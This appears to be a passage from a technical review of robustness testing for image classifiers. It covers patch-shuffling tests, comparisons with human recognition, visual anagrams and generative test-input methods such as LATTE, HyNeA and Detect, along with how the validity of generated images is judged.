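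L_ce is the ordinary loss on the intact image with label y, K is the number of classes and pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The weight λ was 1.5 in most runs. The second term is smallest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With 1,000 classes, an even spread gives log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. If the model puts 90% on "magpie" and divides the rest equally, the term rises to about 9.2, so training discourages such confidence. Another version of the loss sets no target and instead pushes the predictions for x and x̃ apart.

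The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/16, trained only on ImageNet, when the destroyed images are made by rotation. Rand-Augment is a standard form of ordinary augmentation.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77.6% | 6.7% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Basic + negative augmentation | 78.2% | 7.0% | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Rand-Augment | 79.1% | 7.2% | 55.2% | 23.0% |
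| Rand-Augment + negative augmentation | 79.3% | 8.1% | 56.4% | 23.8% |

The gains are small but probably real. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, a gain of 1.6 points means that the model avoids about 3% of its former errors, and Rand-Augment alone achieves nearly three times as much. The gains recur across more than twenty settings. When Qin and colleagues repeated one experiment four times with a much larger training set, the results varied by 0.3 points or less, while the gains were 0.8 to 1.0 points on the three robustness sets. The method doubles the number of images in each training step, but the extra images alone don't explain the improvement, because doubling the batch without negative augmentation made the model slightly worse.

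The gains were small even though the training worked as intended, reducing accuracy on the altered images almost to the level of guessing. If the cues that survive shuffling were a main cause of the transformer's weakness on corrupted images and drawings, removing its reliance on them should have helped more.

The model may have learned only to detect the grid of sharp seams that shuffled and rotated patches leave. It could then satisfy the new loss by lowering its confidence on images with seams, without changing how it treats ordinary photographs. The test with conflicting cues partly supports this explanation, since the share of decisions based on texture fell only from 71.7% to 66.5%.

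This result is awkward for anyone using Vision Checklist, because the retrained model would fail a test of fully rotated images almost completely, even though it is slightly better than the original on all four test sets in the table.

### What people can still recognise

Both sides make a claim about people without having measured it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models on the same shuffled images. Twenty participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 everyday categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and models each kept when the images were cut into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and the pieces shuffled.

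| | 3 × 3 grid | 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% |

Du and colleagues' scoring is reasonable at these settings. People still recognise nearly all the images on the coarse grid and about three-quarters on the finer one, and no model does better, so a model that fails is missing something people can see. The basic ResNet-50 fails badly, but the same design with modern training keeps more than twice as much of its accuracy, so the weakness is not inherent to convolutional networks.

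Burgert and colleagues counted a model's answer only if its confidence exceeded 50%, which made the models look weaker. When they took the top answer instead, ConvNeXtV2's score rose to 74.8% on the finer grid, almost the same as people's. The participants saw each image only briefly, and might have done better with more time.

Qin and colleagues divided images into a 12 by 12 grid of 144 pieces, four times as many as the finest grid in the table, and their model had to choose among 1,000 labels instead of 16. People may well fail on most of those images. The two positions conflict much less when each is applied only to the kind of images it was meant for.

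It also matters whether the patches are shuffled or rotated. Burgert and colleagues compared the edges in altered images with those in the originals, on a scale where 1 means no change. On a 6 by 6 grid, shuffling scored 0.18 and rotation 0.29. Rotation breaks the outlines where patches meet but leaves each part of the object roughly where it was, so making an object unrecognisable should require a finer grid or a larger share of altered patches than shuffling does.

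Whether a model should still recognise a shuffled image also depends on what the picture shows. For most ImageNet classes, shuffling hurt a ResNet-50 more than smoothing away the texture did, but recognition of corn, guacamole, zebras, spider's webs and stone walls depended unusually little on shape. It is reasonable to expect a model to recognise a stone wall after almost any amount of shuffling, but much less reasonable for a teapot. The type of imagery matters too. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite images, where a class may be "farmland", were hurt less by shuffling and more by the removal of texture than models for everyday photographs.

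### One operator, two expectations

A tester can use the same operator for two opposite tests, depending on what people can still see.

| People shown the altered image | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all name the object | Invariance | The label stays the same |
| Some name it | No fixed answer | The tester reports the model's accuracy next to people's |
| Hardly anyone names it | Directional | Confidence in the original label falls by a set amount |

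Suppose a model labels a photograph "teapot" with 92% confidence. If the tester cuts the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffles the pieces, the model should still answer "teapot". With a very fine grid, where people see only scraps of china, the tester might require the model's confidence to fall by at least 50 points. The model would then pass if its confidence dropped to 30%, but not if it stayed at 85%.

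Each test catches a failure that the other misses. A model that has learned to reject any image with visible seams would pass the fine test and fail the coarse one. A transformer without position vectors would do the reverse, at least if the pieces lined up with its patches.

Researchers already use the second expectation in test-time adaptation, where a model goes on adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it meets in use and needs to know which of its own predictions to trust. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) shows that confidence alone can be a poor guide. In the worst group of Waterbirds, the model's most confident predictions were less accurate than the others. The method proposed there therefore shuffles each image and measures

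d = p_ŷ(x) − p_ŷ(x′),

where ŷ is the label the model gives to the intact image x, and x′ is the shuffled copy. A large d suggests that the prediction depended on the shape of the object, so the model learns more from that image. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines both expectations, using shuffling as a change that should alter the meaning and a change of style as one that should not.

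The 2024 method worked best with a 4 by 4 grid. Judging by Burgert and colleagues' figures for 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 grids, most people would still recognise the object at that setting, so it is reasonable to expect a model to lose some confidence but keep the same label.

Qin and colleagues' loss has complete uncertainty as its target, which is also too strict for most destroyed images. Scraps of spotted fur don't show which cat they came from, but they do rule out fire engines. A good model would divide its confidence among a few dozen furry animals, and a directional test should accept that result.

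### Rearrangements with a right answer

Even a well-chosen shuffle test can't show whether a model uses the overall arrangement of an object. The model may give the same label because it ignores the arrangement or because it can recognise the object without it. A change of label may be due to the seams between patches, much as black squares can change the label in an occlusion test.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pictures that have a right answer in both arrangements. The same sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Doshi and colleagues made the pictures with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the model calculated how to change one arrangement to look more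 like a wolf and the other to look more like an elephant, and the program combined the two changes.

The set has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine animals. A model scores only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly, which happens by chance about once in 81 tries. A model that ignored the arrangement of the patches would give both pictures the same label and never score.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs right |
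|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| BagNet-33, which sees at most 33 pixels at a time | 61.3% | 5.5% |

The first two models are almost equal on ImageNet but 54 points apart on the anagrams. With only 72 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Some of it might arise because the pictures imitate paintings, which were probably more common in SigLIP's training data, or because Doshi and colleagues obtained SigLIP's answers by comparing images with text instead of using an ImageNet classifier. But DINOv2 did use such a classifier and also did far better than the ordinary ViT. BagNet's low score shows that the seams between pieces don't reveal the answer.

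These results suggest that a steep drop in accuracy after shuffling is not a reliable sign that a model uses overall shape. A standard ResNet-50 got only 16.7% of the pairs right, although shuffling hurts this kind of network badly. Burgert and colleagues explain this drop by the network's reliance on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, which a cut destroys. Shuffling hurts CLIP about as little as it hurts people, and SigLIP, which is trained similarly, is among the best models at anagrams. A good model can apparently use the arrangement of the parts when it is intact and still recognise the image from the parts alone when it is not.

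*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that recent studies increasingly find human-like use of shape in vision models. Some evidence of how this works comes from Doshi and colleagues, who restricted attention in the middle layers of DINOv2 so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two places away. The model's anagram score dropped sharply. Blocking those nearby patches instead made little difference. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that DINOv2 preserves explicit position information in its middle layers, while a transformer trained on labels does not.

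Across the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested, the anagram score also correlated with robustness to noise (0.81, compared with 0.62 for the older measure of shape against texture). Better training could explain both, so the correlation doesn't show that sensitivity to arrangement makes a model robust. The main obstacle to including anagrams in a checklist is that they exist for only nine animals. A tester who wants them for teapots or stop signs has to generate new ones and check that people can recognise both pictures.

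## How do generative models make new test images?

Patch operators can hide or rearrange only what a photograph already shows. None of the 10⁵⁹ variants of a cougar photograph shows the cougar from behind, in snow or next to a car. To test a new pose, setting or kind of object, the tester needs pictures that don't exist yet. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio et al., 2026) sorts the programs that make test images into three families by what they change.

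| Family | What the program changes | Strength | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided pixel changes | The pixels of an existing image | Needs no model of the subject | The scene stays the same |
| Description-based | An explicit description of the scene or object, which software then draws | Exact control, and a known label | Someone has to write the description and the software |
| Latent-space | The internal code from which a generative model produces an image | Realistic images with new content | The generator determines which images are possible |

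The simulated scenes in Ruiz and colleagues' occlusion tests are description-based. The program places every object, so the right answer is known. Weissl and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive for complex images, because someone must first list everything that can vary. That is feasible for a road with lanes and cars, but hardly feasible for all the photographs that might show a dog.

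### Altering pixels under guidance

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, start from an unlabelled image on which several models agree, and change it until one of them gives a different answer. If models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to supply the right label. The program picks one model, j, and follows the gradient that increases

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x),

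where Fₖ(x)[c] is model k's confidence in the original label c. The first term keeps the other models confident and the second makes model j less so. In the third, fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues call the share of neurons activated so far neuron coverage, by analogy with the share of a program's code that its tests have run. Raising it is meant to stop the search from finding the same fault over and over.

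Pei and colleagues limit the program to changes that a camera might meet: a lighter or darker image, one altered rectangle, or many tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. If the program could change any pixel, it would produce the faint noise of an adversarial example. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. Across 15 networks, nine of them for images, the program found about one disagreement per second on a laptop.

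The method can't find errors that all the models share, and it needs the models' gradients. Its black rectangles can cause the same missingness bias as blacked-out patches. Its main limitation is that each test image still shows the scene in the original photograph.

### From a text prompt to a named weakness

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, describe the picture in words and leave the drawing to a text-to-image model. They look for a caption z that makes the classifier f fail more often on class y than it does on ordinary pictures of that class:

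P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y).

This is close to Gao and colleagues' definition of a bug, except that a generator supplies as many images as the tester wants. The search uses only the classifier's outputs. For flies, it works as follows.

1. **Generate.** Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, draws many pictures from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The classifier labels them, and its failure rate is the base rate. In the main experiment, an image counts as a failure only if the top three guesses miss the right answer.
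2. **Group.** The program sorts the failures by the wrong label and by visual similarity. This step is optional and saves computation.
3. **Caption.** Flamingo, a captioning model, describes the failures in short sentences, such as "it is on a yellow flower". Wiles and colleagues force each caption to begin with the original prompt, so that it always names the true class.
4. **Generate again.** Imagen draws new pictures from the caption, and the classifier labels those too.
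5. **Compare and shorten.** If the new failure rate exceeds the base rate, the caption is a candidate explanation. The program then tries each sentence separately and drops adjectives, to find out which part matters.

For flies, only "it is on a flower" remained. The fourth step matters most because it tests the caption on images that were not used to suggest it. Slice discovery on a fixed dataset often has too few images for this test.

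Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on three classes chosen at random, each paired with a wrong label that they chose by hand.

| Class and added caption | Any failure, before → after | Specific wrong label, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chain-link fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

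The wrong label "bee" became about 500 times as common and "chain-link fence" about 3,700 times. The ratios are large partly because the base rates are tiny. Even with a flower in the picture, the network passed about 96% of the tests. The increases are still well established, because Wiles and colleagues kept generating images until they had 20 with the chosen wrong label, which took 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats. With 20 failures on each side of the comparison, chance could make a ratio wrong by a factor of about two, and the smallest of the three ratios is 14.

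In the same search on 36 more pairs of labels, the rate of jeeps labelled "snowplow" rose from 0.3% to 18% when the jeeps were in snow, and the rate of robins labelled "hummingbird" rose from 0.003% to 7% when the robins were flying. Two vision transformers also mistook flies on flowers for bees more often than other flies, but in only 0.023% and 0.003% of cases.

Different networks share many of the failures. Wiles and colleagues captioned the hard photographs in ImageNet-A and generated 12,332 images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. Models pretrained on a larger dataset failed on 39 to 53%.

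### Do the failures occur on real photographs?

A classifier might fail on generated images because of some trace that the generator leaves. To check this, Wiles and colleagues first repeated the test with 30 images per prompt from another generator, DALL-E 2. The classifier labelled none of the plain flies as bees, but it mislabelled nine of the flies on flowers that way, or 30%, compared with 0.72% for Imagen. Flowers made the error more common with both generators, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the generator.

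They then took 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. Adding "on flower" to the query raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from none to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of crayfish labelled "chain-link fence" from none to four. This is weak evidence, because even if the flowers made no difference, both errors would fall among the flower photographs about one time in four. If the nets made no difference, all four errors would fall among the net photographs about one time in eighteen.

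A larger trial tested five ResNet-50 networks on up to 100 images for each prompt in the 36 additional pairs. For six pairs, the predicted error was more common with the added description. For example, the networks classified flying robins as hummingbirds 10.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for robins in general. For the other 30 pairs, the networks never made the predicted error, with or without the added description.

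Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal those failures. That may be true of the rare ones, but twelve of the 30 captions had failure rates above 3% on generated images. At a true rate of 3%, 100 photographs would contain at least one failure 95% of the time. For the most extreme caption, a white envelope with a red dot, the network labelled 75% of the generated images "ping-pong ball" and none of the real ones. Either the search engine returned photographs that didn't fit the captions, which is likely for such an odd envelope, or the network has this weakness mainly on generated images. The pipeline is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each needs testing on photographs that someone has checked against the caption.

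### Moving towards another class: LATTE

Captions can describe only what people have words for. Latent-space methods instead modify the generator's internal codes for images. In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a code, and a decoder network turns the code back into an image. Because similar pictures have similar codes, a small change to a code tends to produce a slightly different picture instead of noise.

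Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, present LATTE, which takes a seed image and an anchor, an image from a different class. It encodes both and moves the seed's code part of the way towards the anchor's. They divide the line between the two codes into ten equal steps, so the new code is in effect

z′ = z_seed + (E/10)(z_anchor − z_seed),

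with E = 3 by default, or 30% of the way. The program then replaces each part of z′ with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 that the autoencoder learned in training. This keeps the code close to ones the decoder can turn into plausible images. Each anchor gives one test image, and further anchors give further directions from the same seed.

LATTE makes images without optimising an objective or using the tested model. It relies on the idea that models are less certain between classes. In the main test, the model should give the new image the same label as the seed. Duan and colleagues applied LATTE to six networks, using 100 correctly classified seeds for each. The table compares it with two older latent-space methods, SINVAD and Mimicry, on ResNet-50 and ImageNet. SINVAD changes a latent code step by step, while Mimicry mixes the codes of two images and searches for the mixture at which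 the model's answer is about to change.

| Method | Failures, budget of 10,000 images | Time for 10,000 images | Average drift on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 815 | 72 s | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 5,429 | 198 s | 0.114 |
| LATTE | 6,284 | 51 s | 0.066 |

Drift is the distance between the DINOv2 embeddings of the seed and the test image, and is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. LATTE found the most failures with the least drift on all six networks. A second experiment tested whether two models agree on the new image. On three simpler datasets, LATTE found 2,756 to 4,991 disagreements per 10,000 images, 1.8 to 3.8 times as many as the next best method.

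A changed label isn't necessarily wrong. If the seed is a husky and the anchor a malamute, an image 30% of the way between them may have no clear correct label. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a change as a sign of instability rather than a definite error, but they did not ask people to label the images. Low drift doesn't guarantee that the correct label stayed the same, because a small stroke can turn a 3 into an 8.

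Duan and colleagues' counts also lack a baseline, because they report only E = 1 to 5. An autoencoder loses some detail even when its code is unaltered, and this loss alone could change a label. Running the test at E = 0, where the seed is encoded and decoded without being moved, would show how many of the 6,284 failures come from the reconstruction. They also give two different counts for one of the digit classifiers at the same setting, 2,875 and over 4,300, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

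### Steering a diffusion model: HyNeA

Weissl and colleagues' HyNeA starts from random noise instead of a seed photograph. A diffusion model first draws an ordinary picture, X, such as a goldfish. HyNeA keeps that model's weights fixed and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers, adding the copy's output to the original's at each step of the drawing. The connections start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first. HyNeA then adjusts the copy's weights and redraws the picture as X′, repeating this until the tested model gives the wrong answer. It therefore searches over the copy's weights, and it starts a new search for each test image.

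For a classifier, the quantity to minimise is

L = ‖X′ − X‖ + CE(f(X′), t).

The first term is the overall difference in pixel values between the new picture and the original. The second, cross-entropy, is small when the tested model f gives a high probability to a chosen wrong label t. To reduce L, the program computes gradients back through the tested model and the whole drawing process, so it needs access to the model's internals.

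Weissl and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers (WideResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-M and the transformer ViT-L-16) on ten classes. They compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, which adds noise to a diffusion model's codes and recombines them.

| ImageNet results | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that changed the label | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| Runs of the tested model per test image | 17–25 | about 2,500 | 282–700 |
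| Structural similarity to the first picture (1 = identical) | 0.74–0.78 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.35–0.57 |

HyNeA also succeeded every time on a ResNet-50 that recognises facial attributes, compared with 47% of the time for GIFTbench and 1% for Mimicry. On YOLOv8, which detects objects in street scenes, HyNeA changed all of the targeted detections, while GIFTbench changed 72%.

HyNeA's 100% success rate on every model reflects how well its search works and gives almost no information about the models. The program keeps searching until the model fails, so the success rate can't be treated as a failure rate. To compare models, a tester would have to measure how much the picture had to change before each one failed, and the three classifiers hardly differ on that measure.

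HyNeA takes one to two minutes to generate each image. At the average speed for WideResNet-50, 10,000 images would take about eleven days on one machine, so HyNeA suits a close study of a few classes better than a large checklist. Its objective is also much like that of an adversarial attack. Weissl and colleagues argue that making every change through the diffusion model keeps the images realistic, and their examples mostly support this. But HyNeA outputs only an image and a wrong label, without identifying which feature caused the error.

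### Changing one feature at a time

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a program that uses the image generator StyleGAN. StyleGAN makes each image from thousands of numbers, called channels. Many channels control a single visible feature, such as the width of a face or the frame of a pair of glasses. Detect searches the channels one at a time.

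It first calculates how strongly each of the 9,088 channels in the face generator affects the tested model's score for the label, and keeps the most influential ones in each layer. It shifts each of these by a fixed amount in the direction that should lower the score, and redraws the image. If the score falls by more than 40%, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, compares the two pictures and judges whether the relevant feature changed. The judgement decides what Detect does next:

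- If the glasses changed, the label may rightly change too. Detect adjusts the shift to find the point where the model's answer flips, and the vision-language model relabels the picture.
- If only something irrelevant changed, such as the eyebrows, the answer should have stayed the same. Detect records a spurious feature, one that affects the model's answer although it has no bearing on the task.

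The main comparison is between two models that detect eyeglasses. Their accuracy on the usual test set is nearly the same, at 99.7% for a ResNet-50 and 99.2% for a vision transformer called SWAG. Of the influential channels that Detect found repeatedly, 65% were relevant for ResNet-50 and 41% for SWAG. The gap is wider when counting altered images instead of channels, at 79% and 33%. The ResNet-50's spurious features included eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG's included face width and lighting.

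Chen and colleagues trained all of ResNet-50 on faces but only the last layers of SWAG, and they suspect that this difference explains the result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that transformers rely more on irrelevant features. The channels are also not perfectly separate, so a shift meant to change the eyebrows may slightly alter the glasses.

Without its relevance step, Detect took 1.3 seconds per image for glasses, compared with 97 for Mimicry. Chen and colleagues also omitted this step when testing a classifier of 78 dog breeds, because a general vision-language model can't reliably identify the features that define a breed. They omitted it again when testing YOLOv8's detection of cars. There, Mimicry's images were closer than Detect's to the point where the model's output changes, perhaps because changing one small feature is rarely enough to make YOLOv8 miss a car.

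### More failures or more realistic images?

Every method above has a setting that trades realism for failures. In LATTE it is E, which controls how far the image moves towards the anchor. Raising E produced more failures, but the gain levelled off at about E = 3 or 4, while drift kept rising, to roughly 0.29 for handwritten digits at E = 5. If the image moved far enough, it would become one of the anchor's class, and the apparent failure would be a correct answer. In HyNeA the setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. A high rate finds failures quickly but spoils the image, and a very low one can take 20 minutes per image.

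Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured the trade-off directly by varying truncation in StyleGAN. Truncation pulls a code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and lower values give more typical pictures. For each setting, two people looked at 25 images that a classifier got wrong and judged whether each was a valid example of its class. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between the accepted images.

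| ψ | Digits (MNIST): valid | Digits: diversity | Objects (CIFAR-10): valid | Objects: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 44% | 0.194 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 64% | 0.338 |

With only 25 images per cell, the rise from 44 to 80% is probably real, but the dip afterwards could easily be chance. For digits, moderate truncation also doubled the share of starting codes that led to a valid failure, from 2.2 to 4.4%. Making images more realistic therefore reduces the number of failures mainly when the tester counts invalid ones. Truncation does, however, reduce variety.

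Counting only valid failures also changes how the methods compare. HyNeA and GIFTbench both had a success rate of 100%, but in a small survey, people thought that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. Multiplying these percentages by the success rates gives about 79 valid failures per 100 attempts for HyNeA, 46 for GIFTbench and 26 for Mimicry.

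### What a generator rarely draws

A generator produces some things too often and others hardly ever, and both distort the test results. Wiles and colleagues estimate that 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, whereas about one in 10,000 real crayfish is. Suppose a classifier fails on half of all blue crayfish and 1% of the rest. Its failure rate would be about 5.4% on the generated images and 1.0% on real crayfish, and most of the failures on generated images would involve blue crayfish, which few users will ever encounter.

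Generators also tend to produce clear, typical views. The ResNet-50 that failed on 0.11% of generated Persian cats failed on 16% of those in the ImageNet test set. For crayfish, the rates were 0.93% and 18%. A low failure rate on generated images therefore does not show that a model is reliable.

Images that a generator rarely makes are harder to notice than images it makes too often. ImageNet contains a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which Imagen would almost never produce when asked for a lawnmower. An automatic search that starts from ordinary prompts can also miss a weakness similar to the one it finds. For Persian cats, the search settled on green backgrounds, where the classifier mistook the cat for a snow leopard in 0.0032% of images. When Wiles and colleagues wrote a prompt with the cat walking in snow, this error was five times as common and the total failure rate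 reached 8.15%. The search had missed this, presumably because few of the cats it generated were in snow.

Latent-space methods have the same problem more severely, because they can produce only images that their decoder can generate. If the generator and the tested model are trained on the same photographs, the tests will omit any setting missing from those photographs, even though the model is likely to be weak there. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by taking generators trained on large, varied collections and adapting them to the task with a few thousand images.

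## How do we know that a generated image still shows what its label says?

A tester who rotates a few patches of a teapot photograph can be fairly sure that it still shows a teapot. A generated image offers no such assurance. If the picture has turned into something else, a model that changes its answer may be right. Checking for this involves three properties that are easy to confuse. An image is valid if people can confidently give it a label from the task, it preserves its label if they still give it the label of the original, and it is realistic if it looks like a real photograph. Suppose a generator starts from a dog and the tested model names animals:

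| Generated image | Valid? | Label preserved? | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cartoon of the dog | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lifelike cat | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lifelike car | No | No | Yes |
| Scraps of fur and grass | No | No | No |

If an image generated with the label "dog" actually shows a cat, a model that answers "cat" is correct, but an automatic test that expects "dog" marks that answer wrong. If the image shows a car, none of the labels available to an animal classifier is correct.

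Researchers define validity in different ways. Weissl and colleagues consider a cartoon a doubtful test input even if its object is recognisable. Merabishvili and colleagues asked people whether each image was a valid example of its class, which combines validity and label preservation in one question.

Weissl and colleagues' survey of HyNeA, Mimicry and GIFTbench also had people rate realism, separately from label preservation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.75 for HyNeA, 0.44 for GIFTbench and 0.39 for Mimicry, the same order as for label preservation. Only 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and GIFTbench's scores rest on just four images. The realism ratings correlated well (0.82) with FID, an automatic score that compares a set of generated images with real ones.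 A program can therefore estimate realism, but a realistic image of a cat would score well even if it was supposed to show something else.

### Five generators and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella (2022) made the largest comparison of these properties in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They ran five generators of three kinds. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a generative model, and DeepJanus traces a digit as a set of curves, bends the curves and redraws the digit. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet.

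Every generator started from images of one class, either the digit 5 or pizza, and searched for versions that the tested network got wrong. Riccio and Tonella collected 100 of these images per generator for each digit dataset and 20 per generator for ImageNet. DeepJanus could not run on ImageNet because there was no suitable way to draw a pizza from curves. They then recruited 220 people online and had two of them look at each image. Each person either chose a class or rejected the image as not belonging to the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of images that people found valid, and the second is the share of the valid images that kept their label.

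| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| SINVAD | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

For house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. People could read 90% of the house numbers generated by SINVAD, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, as labelled, and the rest showed other digits.

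The results for ImageNet look much better, but the evidence is thin. People agreed about only ten of SINVAD's pizza images, so its 83% means five images out of six. They also chose among four options (pizza, the network's answer, another object or no object), which is far easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. Feature Perturbations' perfect score covers 20 images of one food.

### What happens to a count of failures

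The generators reported every image in this study as a failure because the network's answer differed from the starting label. For house numbers, the five generators reported 500 failures. People disagreed about whether 134 of these images were valid and rejected another 70. Of the remaining 296, about 114 still showed a 5, the starting label, so people confirmed fewer than a quarter of the reported failures.

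The correction can also reverse a comparison between generators. Of 100 house-number images from each, people confirmed about 41 failures for DeepXplore and 6 for SINVAD. SINVAD would have to report nearly seven times as many failures as DeepXplore to have the same number confirmed.

The network may still be wrong about some of the images that changed label. If the 5 has become a 1 and the network answers "7", it is wrong about the new digit too. The 38% is therefore a lower limit on the share of valid images that the network got wrong, but counting the additional errors requires comparing its answers with people's.

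Changed labels are common among reported failures because the generators alter an image until the network changes its answer, and a good network changes its answer when the digit has become a different one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated images no longer show the digit in their label. A network that is right 99% of the time will fail on about 9 of the other 900, and nearly all of the 100 will also count as failures, so only about 8% of the reported failures will be on images that still match their label. For a network that is right 80% of the time, the figure is about 64%. A raw count of failures is therefore less meaningful for a better model. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found something similar for validity, with failure images more likely to be invalid when the tested system was good.

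A tester can estimate how many reported failures are genuine without looking at every image. If a program reports 5,000 failures and people find that 76 of a random 200 still match their labels, the estimate is 1,900 genuine failures. The margin of error on 38% is 6.7 percentage points, so the true number is probably between about 1,560 and 2,240. The sample has to come from the failures, because the search concentrates mislabelled images there and a sample of all generated images would contain too few of them.

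### Validators based on reconstruction

Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs, SelfOracle and DAIV, that check validity automatically. Both train an autoencoder, with encoder E and decoder D, on the same images as the tested model. In its simplest form, the check accepts an image x if

‖x − D(E(x))‖ ≤ τ,

that is, if the reconstruction error is no greater than a threshold τ. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error should indicate an invalid image.

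SelfOracle and DAIV choose the threshold τ differently. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and sets τ to reject a chosen share of those images, here 0.01%. DAIV uses a second dataset that should fail the check, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the τ that best separates the two datasets.

On average, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. A program that accepted every image would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, because people found most of the images valid, though Riccio and Tonella call the validators' agreement a good match. A validator is useful only if it catches invalid images, and of the 95 that people rejected, DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of the images they caught were black-and-white house numbers generated by DeepJanus. The validators rejected nearly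 all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, including all 46 that people could read.

The validators misjudged most of DeepXplore's handwritten digits. They accepted all 18 images that people found invalid and rejected at least 60 of the 75 valid ones. Original MNIST digits have a completely black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unlike those the autoencoder was trained on, even though people can still read the digit easily. DeepXplore also made some images almost entirely white or black. These probably passed because a nearly blank image is easy to reconstruct.

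On ImageNet the validators failed in the opposite way, by accepting every image. An autoencoder trained on over a million varied photographs learns edges, colours and textures from which it can rebuild almost anything. Some of SINVAD's pizzas were incoherent patchworks, but their reconstruction error was low because each small part resembled the training data. The error does not measure whether the parts add up to an object, which is what makes an image valid. For DAIV's second dataset, Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities, but the autoencoder rebuilt the faces about as well as the ImageNet pictures, so no threshold could separate the two.

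Neither program checks label preservation at all. A clear 1 is easy to reconstruct even if the test expects a 5.

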